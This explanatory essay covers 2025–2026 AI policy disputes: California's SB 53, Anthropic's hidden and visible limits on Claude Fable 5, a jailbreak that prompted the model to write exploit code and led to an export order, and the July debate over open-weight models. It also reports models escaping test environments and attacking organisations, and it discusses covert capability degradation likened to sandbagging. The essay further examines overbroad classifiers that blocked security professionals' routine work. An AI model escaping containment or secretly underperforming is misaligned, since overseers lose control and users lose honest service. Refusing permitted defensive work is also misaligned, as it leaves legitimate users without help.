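SB 53 was also close to what Anthropic had wanted in July 2024, when it asked California to make companies publish their safety protocols and tell the truth about them, without prescribing what the protocols contained, and to allow 15 days for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, but the main duties in SB 53 fall on the largest companies that train those models, which makes that objection look less decisive.

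### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI. David Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups.

Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and persuaded it that a federal standard was important. Amodei responded in a longer statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

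Sacks's claim about responsibility does not fit the history well. Wiener and his sponsors started work on SB 1047 without Anthropic, which then refused to back the first version. The charge that Anthropic wanted to burden startups also conflicts with the text of SB 53. The evidence better supports a narrower accusation, that Anthropic helped turn its own practices into law. But OpenAI, Google and Meta could afford to follow those practices at least as easily as Anthropic could, so requiring them by law would do little to disadvantage its main competitors.

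Amodei's argument about customers also leaves out startups that build on free open-weight models instead of paying for Claude. A company could want its customers to thrive and still gain from rules that made life harder for those other startups. SB 53 contains no such rules.

### What the exemptions answered

Other states have since followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which includes an audit requirement that Wiener had dropped from SB 53. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier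 developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These thresholds largely address the complaint that safety laws would burden small companies with paperwork. In California, a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish basic information and report serious incidents, but few startups will train such a model, and the duties are light.

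However, a lab's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A lab with billions of dollars from investors but no product could fall below the revenue threshold while training a very capable model. Newsom's warning about dangerous small models applies to these laws at least as strongly as it did to SB 1047.

The exemptions do even less to address the open-weight developers' main objection, since Meta earns far more than $500 million and would not have been exempt. Wiener met that objection by leaving the shutdown and liability duties out of SB 53, but a future legislature could restore them without changing the revenue threshold. No exemption satisfies critics such as Ng, who think governments should regulate the use of AI but not the development of models.

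## Developers' reaction to the limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits it had set itself on hacking, biological work and building rival language models. Andrew Ng accepted the first two limits but not the third, which users could not see in operation. Three days after the release, the US government forced the model off the market over an unrelated security concern.

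### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same trained parameters but different safeguards. Only a few vetted organisations that defend critical software could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to everyone and had more restrictions. Most of Fable 5's restrictions relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for restricted subjects. When a classifier flagged a conversation in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

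The table shows each limit from the launch to September 1, when Anthropic released an update, Fable 5.1. Its main sources are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the two models' abilities and risks, and two later Anthropic announcements, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1*.

| Limit | At launch | Anthropic's reason | By September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
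| Cybersecurity | Older model answers, with a notice | Attackers could use the help | Fable finds software flaws, but penetration testing and exploits still go to an older model |
| Biology and chemistry | The same, for almost all biology | Risk of weapons | Far fewer blocks on health and teaching questions; professional research still goes to an older model |
| Distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs) | Older model answers, with a notice | Copies might lack safeguards | Stricter |
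| Developing frontier language models | Fable gives weaker answers, with no notice | Less careful developers would advance faster | Older model answers, with a notice (since June) |
| Privacy | Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days | Detecting attempts to bypass safeguards | Eligible customers can opt for no retention |

The cyber and biology limits have the strongest safety case. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The company also judged that the unrestricted model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. These limits cost Anthropic business, since security firms and drug companies would have paid for the work it refused. Anthropic also annoyed customers by keeping data for 30 days, and according to DeepLearning.AI's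 *Behold Mythos!* (2026), it ruled out training new models on that data.

The other two limits, on distillation and frontier development, protected Anthropic's market position as well as the public. A distilled copy of Fable 5 could reach the public without safeguards and also undercut Fable 5 on price. The limit on frontier development looked even more commercial. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic called the restrictions "competitive use safeguards" in a system card heading.

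### The hidden limit

Developers found the limit on frontier development in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert quotes the original wording in his Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The limit covered requests about building the systems that train the largest models, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or retraining a small part of the model. The user would still get a reply, with no sign that it had been weakened.

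The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger within those organisations. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer did, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

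The secrecy also affected people whom the classifier never flagged. A student who asked Claude for help training a small model and got a poor answer could not tell whether the question was hard, Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered.

Lambert used the term "categorically misaligned AI" for a model that becomes less intelligent without its user's knowledge. The term is reasonable here, since Anthropic had set the model against its users' intentions without telling them. The system card even includes tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

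Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy had greatly strengthened the case of those who think labs hype safety as an excuse for acting like monopolists (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He did not say that these people were right. Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect, said that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to Futurism. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating such abilities slows science and is "net negative for humanity".

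Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. But these critics chose to post about the policy, and others wrote about other things. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, focused on how well the model performed rather than on the restrictions.

### Anthropic's reasons and its reversal

Anthropic based its case for the limit on the danger of its own models. If Fable 5 helped other developers build equally powerful systems, some of them might release those systems with weaker safeguards, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Anthropic said it was unsure how serious this risk was, but a company that believed in the risk and sold the help anyway would be hard to defend. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough, because the developers most willing to break the terms would also be the most likely to cut corners on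 safety.

The system card contains evidence against the urgency of this argument. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers, and saw no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. However, a tool can speed up a rival's work considerably without replacing anyone.

Anthropic also had a technical reason for hiding the limit, which it explained in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Someone who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to withstand probing and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and flag fewer innocent requests. These benefits depended on withholding information that users would need to complain about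 a mistake.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised, called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests in its apps would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason, or could have an older model answer instead, according to Anthropic (2026).

The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the limit in place, which mattered more to some critics than to others. Lambert had called the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and had asked why AI research requests were not treated the same way. After the change, Lambert credited Anthropic for acting quickly but said it had not fully restored trust. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely.

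Ng took a similar position to Willison later that month in a letter to readers, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026). Ng wrote that the limits on hacking and bioweapons "seem well justified on safety grounds", but called the limit on competing models a "raw demonstration of power". Ng argued that this limit was unfair because Anthropic had built its business on open research, including the Transformer paper that Ng's former team at Google published freely, and was now restricting others' research. Ng also compared Anthropic with Microsoft, which does not forbid people to use its tools to write competing software.

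The comparison with Microsoft works only if Anthropic is wrong about the danger, since nobody thinks a rival word processor could cause a catastrophe. Ng thought Anthropic was wrong and wrote that its safety argument "rang hollow", but the letter does not examine the argument in detail. Someone who took the danger seriously could accept everything Ng said about fairness and still support the limit.

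### The government's order

On the afternoon of June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the extension of export controls to AI models as unprecedented.

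The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards, so most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research.

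Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It said several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Those models included the Chinese Kimi K2.7, which an American export control could not keep from foreigners. If Anthropic is right, the order did little for security.

Some of Anthropic's other reassurances are harder to accept. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreaks disclosed to the company had produced only benign responses or minor findings. Three days earlier, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute had posted that his team had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that "extracted malicious responses". Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but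 Davies's result sounds more serious than what Anthropic described.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic's protest against the order resembled its users' complaints about the hidden limit. Anthropic objected that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and argued that the government should block models only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Developers could have asked Anthropic for the same kind of process three days earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, later drew a similar parallel when Anthropic did not join other large companies in signing a letter defending open-weight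 models.

Developers who had built Fable 5 into their products probably suffered limited practical damage. The model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so few products can have depended on it completely. The lasting effect was that developers now knew a government could remove a commercial model from every customer within hours, and that the order had directly targeted foreign customers. A developer who has downloaded an open-weight model does not face the risk of losing access in this way.

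### The cost to defenders

Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards overly broad, but did not say how many of those users worked in security. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The clearest evidence that the safeguards blocked defensive work is the list of restricted activities Anthropic published after the model's return.

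Under that list, Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems, and bug bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that both are part of security professionals' daily work, but it blocked them because the same request can come from a contractor or a criminal, and it did not yet have a good way to tell which. Fable 5 was also supposed to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. That is reasonable if the fear is a new kind of attack, but those are also the flaws a defender would most want a better model to find.

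Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 out of every million coding requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks would be mistaken. Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks to be sure of catching the dangerous ones, and this increased the number of mistaken blocks.

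The government's order then led Anthropic to widen the blocks further. Anthropic described the technique in the Amazon report as routine defensive work, but trained the new classifier to block it and warned that the classifier would catch innocent coding and debugging requests more often. Defenders therefore had a more restricted model in July than in June. Anthropic eased the restrictions in September with Fable 5.1, which allowed users to look for vulnerabilities, and predicted about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code.

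### How an outsider could tell safety from self-interest

The limit on frontier development looked like what critics fear from regulatory capture, with a leading company using safety as a reason to make its rivals' work harder. It was not capture in the strict sense, because Anthropic imposed it without any regulator. In Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, one group gives the moral reason for a rule and another benefits commercially, whereas Anthropic did both.

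To infer the motive for the limit, outsiders need to look at choices that a company that feared an AI race would make differently from one that simply wanted to win it. They cannot infer the motive from the limit itself, just as they cannot infer it from a company's support for a safety law.

Now that users can see when they are blocked, a group of academics could test the limit by sending Fable a few hundred ordinary research requests and counting the refusals. If the classifier frequently blocked small university projects, Anthropic's claim to target only frontier development would look doubtful. Nobody outside the company could have checked its figure of 0.03% this way while the limit was hidden. The count would show how broad the limit is but reveal little about whether the blocked requests were dangerous.

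It would take an independent reviewer to judge how much answering the requests blocked by the limit on frontier development would have helped a developer catch up. Anthropic let AISI and others test its cyber safeguards, and it says the US government's AI testing centre agreed that they were extremely strong. The system card's table of contents lists several outside tests of those safeguards but none of that limit. A reviewer could work from a sample of blocked requests and publish the result without revealing any customer's work.

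Anthropic gives vetted security and life-science professionals access to Mythos with fewer restrictions, but the Fable 5.1 announcement mentions no equivalent for AI researchers. Anthropic had said it was worried about developers whose safeguards were weaker than its own. A rule based only on that worry would exempt university researchers who are not building frontier models, and even a rival that could prove its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic could reply that it also wants to slow the overall pace of AI development, which careful rivals would speed up too, and that no competitor would let it inspect their safeguards, but neither is a strong reason to refuse university researchers.

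The most demanding test of the limits would be whether they applied equally to Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had let itself use the best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. In a thread quoted by Willison, Howard said that a company that wants AI to slow down and has the best model should make sure it can't use that model itself. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release.

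A defender of Anthropic could say that its teams work under safeguards the company can check, and that if it stopped, less careful developers would take the lead. This may be true, but a company that only wanted to win would say the same. Anthropic could be more convincing if it applied the limit to its own teams that make models more capable and kept full access for its safety researchers. It would give up some of its lead, which a company interested only in winning would be unlikely to do.

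### Did developers move to open models?

The backlash led Anthropic to give up the hidden limit within two days, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' concerns. Customers got lower costs, more privacy and fewer mistaken blocks. Critics of the limit on frontier development got a notice when it applied to them, but the Fable 5.1 announcement does not mention loosening the limit.

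Evidence that developers switched to open-weight models is much weaker. Ng wrote that the events were "significantly accelerating" efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI that nobody else could cut off, but gave no figures. Lambert reported that the episode had motivated peers who build open models, but they already had reasons to prefer such models, so their enthusiasm is little evidence of how other developers reacted. In the Stack Overflow survey published that October, slightly more developers wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. That doesn't suggest a mass departure, though it doesn't show how opinion changed over the summer.

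Even good usage data would be hard to interpret. While Fable 5 was unavailable, developers had to use something else, and many may have gone back to Opus 4.8. Nvidia had also released a large open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before Fable 5, which could have attracted users on its own. Because the hidden limit and the government's order came three days apart, a rise in the use of open models that June could be a reaction to either. Comparing groups of developers would be the best way to tell which. If web developers had switched as often as people who train large models, the shutdown would be the more likely cause, because Anthropic's limit barely affected web developers.

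## The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models and its effect on cooperation

Some open-model developers feared a ban before the July dispute began. On June 19, a week after the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 off the market, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned that officials might restrict open-source AI next, deliberately or by accident. A Chinese release in July made restrictions look more likely. By the end of July, the largest AI companies had taken public positions on open-weight models, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign a letter defending them.

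### Kimi K3 and the first warnings

In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, Dellinger (2026) relays reports that the Trump administration had already considered two measures. One would have put Chinese labs on a Commerce Department list that restricts foreign companies from operating in the United States without a licence. The other would have made American companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models.

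Axios reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it supported openness within a national framework, but had not explained how the framework would work. It also warned about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the administration had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models.

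### Dean Ball on regulatory risk

Dean Ball, who had criticised Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 in June, was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI. On July 17 he posted a long comment on Kimi K3. He praised the model, doubted that distillation could explain its performance, and said he might accept the open release of a model that added this much risk. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that free models discourage companies from investing in better ones. He expected the state to end up providing AI as a "public good", which he considered a dystopia.

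Ball's argument is a version of the free-rider problem. If a company spends $1 billion training a model and customers can run a free one that is nearly as good, investors will hesitate to fund the next model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) singled out this claim for criticism. The argument is about investment and would apply even if open models were perfectly safe. Someone who wanted AI development to slow down could see the reduced investment as a reason to support open weights.

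Critics objected more to Ball's remarks about regulation. Ball thought officials could drive Chinese models out of American companies without banning them, by warning that the models might contain backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider in). "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. A bank's lawyers might reject a Chinese model after such a warning even if nobody had found a backdoor, because the bank would have to answer to its regulator if one turned up. The government would not need to pass a law or defend its evidence in court.

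Dellinger reads this sentence as advice to the administration and accuses Ball of protecting OpenAI's profits. It could equally be a forecast of what officials would do. It describes a way to get the benefit of regulatory capture without any regulation, and it came from an employee of a company that would gain. It does not show that OpenAI had asked the government for such a warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness".

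David Sacks replied that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He had been accusing Anthropic of something similar for months and now included OpenAI. Dellinger points out that Sacks had interests of his own, reportedly holding nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Dellinger also suggests that Sacks cared more about preventing regulation than about open source.

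### The letter of July 24

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Alignment researchers could use those frameworks too.

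The list of signatories grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 at launch on July 24, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 by July 25, including OpenAI. Google also joined that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on August 3. Willison may have used a slightly older list, since 35 new signatories in a day would be a lot.

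OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without giving up much. Both sell closed models, but the letter did not ask any company to release its model weights, and it did not mention Moonshot or China. TechRadar called it vague enough to support several readings. OpenAI's signature is therefore compatible with its earlier warnings. It fits badly, however, with Sacks's claim that the leading closed labs wanted the government to remove their open competitors.

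Several signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla, had criticised California's SB 1047 two years earlier. The newer names include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Managers decide whether a company signs, and its programmers may disagree, so the 270 signatures don't reliably measure developers' opinions.

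The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source AI, represents software developers more directly than Nvidia does. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, it argued that restrictions would push startups towards a few closed services, at prices set by "the very incumbents advocating for restrictions". This is a very direct accusation of regulatory capture. It accepted that developers should release powerful systems more carefully, and recommended labelling and evaluating open models instead of excluding them.

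### What Anthropic said it wanted

Anthropic replied on July 27 in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. Unlike Ball, he used the term as praise, but published weights also fit the economists' definition of a public good.

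Amodei's greatest worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. It would not matter whether that government published the weights, since the most dangerous model could be one it trained in secret for its own army. His second worry was that someone might misuse a powerful model for cyber or biological attacks, or that the model might have serious alignment problems. Banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither worry, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to attack others.

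He also asked the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt from the tests.

Amodei denied a narrower accusation than the one his critics were making. A government can keep an open model off the market without banning open models as a category. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. A closed model could comply if its filters reliably block dangerous requests, but an open model with the same abilities would have to comply without its filters, because users can remove them. A neutral rule could therefore let Anthropic sell a model while preventing Meta from giving away an equally capable one.

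That result would be sensible if the danger were real, and protectionist otherwise. Amodei wrote that tests should settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, so he did not rule out a safe release. The outcome would then depend largely on who designed the tests and how much weight they gave to abilities that a user could restore.

### The argument about recall

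A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The letter's signatories accept this, and Amodei's argument for testing before release starts from it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily.

If someone discovered a dangerous flaw after release, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers, train a new classifier and bring the model back. An open-weight developer could only publish a safer version and hope people switched, which criminals using the old version would have no reason to do.

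The next step in the argument is that some abilities help attackers more than defenders. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. If this is right, attackers would have the advantage even if defenders had the same model. Since nobody can undo the release, the developer should look for such abilities beforehand.

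Amodei presented the biological example as a worry rather than a finding, writing only that it was "at least as likely" that open access would help attackers more. He also acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. He thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it as well. If it refused, American tests would not stop a Chinese lab from releasing a dangerous model worldwide.

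This problem is serious because open models catch up quickly. Hedlin cites a July estimate from AISI that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If a closed model gains a dangerous new skill in January, an open one could have it between May and August. A safeguard on the closed model gives defenders those months to prepare, but it won't keep the skill away from attackers for good. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a US limit on American releases would hardly lengthen the delay.

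### The argument about inspection

The signatories' safety argument starts with the weaknesses of closed models, which can be stolen or misused and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies supply everybody, any of these failures affects a large part of the economy at once. Publishing weights, they argued, lets many people examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. Attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable tools that no supplier can take away. The signatories concluded that government should tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

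They compared this with open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison fails in one respect. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source library, its maintainers fix the code, and users who install the update are safe even if attackers keep the old version. Updates don't solve the problem when the flaw is in an AI model's safeguards, because the attacker runs their own copy of the model and can leave it unfixed.

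The comparison works better when the model's own user is the potential victim. A hospital that runs an open model can test it for hidden biases, keep a version it trusts, and install a safer one when researchers find a problem. The Open Source Initiative adds that if the government restricted Chinese models, American security researchers would lose the chance to examine them, while everyone else could keep using them. But a model is hard to understand even with access to its weights, which are billions of numbers, and a skilled developer could hide a backdoor that ordinary tests never trigger.

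Incidents disclosed that summer gave some support to the signatories' position. OpenAI, whose models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, mainly sells closed models. Just Security adds that Anthropic then reported that its own models had escaped and attacked three organisations, and that both companies discovered the breaches only days or weeks after they happened. It also took the Hugging Face case as a sign that open-weight systems are better for defensive security work, though Hugging Face said that people were still assessing what this implied.

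These incidents show that a closed lab can lose control of a model, but not that publishing its weights would have been safer. Once OpenAI learned of the break-in, it could still shut down its own systems, which it could not do with a stranger's copy. The Atlantic Council concludes, more modestly, that federal law should treat different technologies even-handedly. It asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American startup's improved version, or to a later version that someone hosts in Europe.

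Amodei and the signatories disagreed mainly about what should happen before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. He wanted the model tested first, while they opposed restricting it without evidence of harm. Five months earlier, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had recommended "selective openness", in which developers base the degree of access on the evidence about a model's risks. Both sides could accept parts of that. Just Security thought government and industry had nearly agreed on testing, and noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to do it.

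### Distillation

The argument over distillation is about how a developer obtains another model's outputs, which is largely separate from whether the developer publishes its own weights. In simple distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. This costs much less than training the weaker model on raw data. A company can do this with its own models, for instance to make a small version that runs on a phone.

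Anthropic accused Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Amodei argued that distillation weakens American export controls by letting Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would allow. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He was less concerned about the published weights than about the companies' support from a state that wanted to overtake the United States.

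The letter's signatories defended distillation as a widely used technique. Willison thought this was the letter's one surprise. But they also said "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, and recommended targeted legal and commercial remedies. Amodei said he wanted the same thing. He and the signatories differed on emphasis, and perhaps on which efforts should count as unlawful.

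According to Truth on the Market, the government itself described the Chinese labs' conduct as involving fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. A law against fraud or smuggling would cover that conduct whether or not the labs later published their weights. Open-model advocates told Axios they feared that officials who treated distillation as theft might end up restricting open models that developers had built independently.

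Critics also questioned whether Anthropic was entitled to complain, pointing out that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). The charge of inconsistency about using other people's work is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

### Who would gain

The commercial interests on the open side are as large as those on the closed side. Cheap models increase demand for computing, because a company that pays less for the model can afford to run it more. Suppose a business pays a closed lab $1 million a year, of which the lab spends $400,000 on chips and cloud services. The business switches to a free model and spends $600,000 a year running it on rented machines. It saves $400,000, the chip and cloud companies gain $200,000 in sales, and the lab loses $1 million in revenue.

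Wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune, which helps explain why Nvidia promoted the letter so strongly. Among the other signatories, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, Meta and Mistral release open models, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers to run them. Others, such as Uber and Spotify, might want cheaper AI. Google and OpenAI have interests on both sides, since each sells closed models and has released open ones.

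Anthropic has less to gain from open weights. It sells access to closed models at premium prices and was preparing to list its shares after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American labs from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is only weak evidence of this, because two of the measures he preferred would also hold back Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because the tighter chip controls he requested would reduce its sales.

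Both the letter and Anthropic's reply have commercial interests behind them, so readers who dismissed safety arguments on that ground would have to dismiss both. It makes more sense to ask which claims someone without a stake could check. AISI, which sells neither models nor chips, made one such check when it estimated the gap in hacking ability.

### Tools and studies that need open weights

Suspicion of Anthropic could do the most harm where alignment researchers rely on other people's code and models. Anthropic's testing tool Petri is an obvious example. Its known developers, Anthropic, AISI and Meridian Labs, all employ people to work on AI safety, so their participation is weak evidence of how independent open-source developers, who are the most likely to resent a frontier lab, would respond. Meridian had taken over Petri two months before the dispute, so a developer who distrusted Anthropic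 in August could still contribute.

Alignment researchers need open weights to read a model's internal activity while it answers, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. To investigate some questions, such as whether a bad habit came from something in the training data, they need that data too. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates models that come only with weights, such as Kimi K3, from those that also come with training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo.

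Researchers still had access to this material after July, and Lambert's timeline lists another large Chinese release, GLM-5.3, in August. Most of the AI researchers in the University College London survey wanted advanced models to be open source, and an American ban on Chinese models would have hurt researchers who study them. But the government would have caused that harm, so it would not have been evidence that open-source developers had stopped cooperating.

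The two sides of the dispute cooperate in some ways. In his reply to the letter, Amodei cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an outside company, on training models in separable parts, which might make open weights safer. Goodfire and EleutherAI signed the letter Anthropic refused to sign, although their research is useful to people who study alignment. On October 22, Lambert, one of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's hidden limit, gave a guest lecture on open models to Harvard's AI safety course. These examples don't show how common such contacts are, but the people involved did not treat open models and safety as opposing causes.

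Anthropic also kept giving code away, and in September it released faster versions of more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made them about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Amodei had said that biology was the field where attackers might have the greatest advantage, but Anthropic evidently judged these specialised models safe enough to improve for everyone. This fits its claim that it objects to dangerous capabilities and not to openness in general.

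### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's largest known contribution to open-source security after the dispute came on October 22. Anthropic worked with Theorem, which specialises in mathematical proofs about software, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they break.

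Fuzzing can find bugs, but it can't show that none remain, because even the fastest fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte inputs, and a proof can cover them all. Claude took the small test programs that feed inputs to each library and proved that they would finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input below a certain size. Where a bug made this untrue, Claude sometimes had to fix the code before it could complete the proof.

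EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, about two per library, and only inputs below 64 megabytes. They apply to the compiled program in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and one type of chip, RISC-V. Most laptops and servers use other chips, so they would run a different compiled version. A library could also give wrong answers without crashing, which these proofs would not detect.

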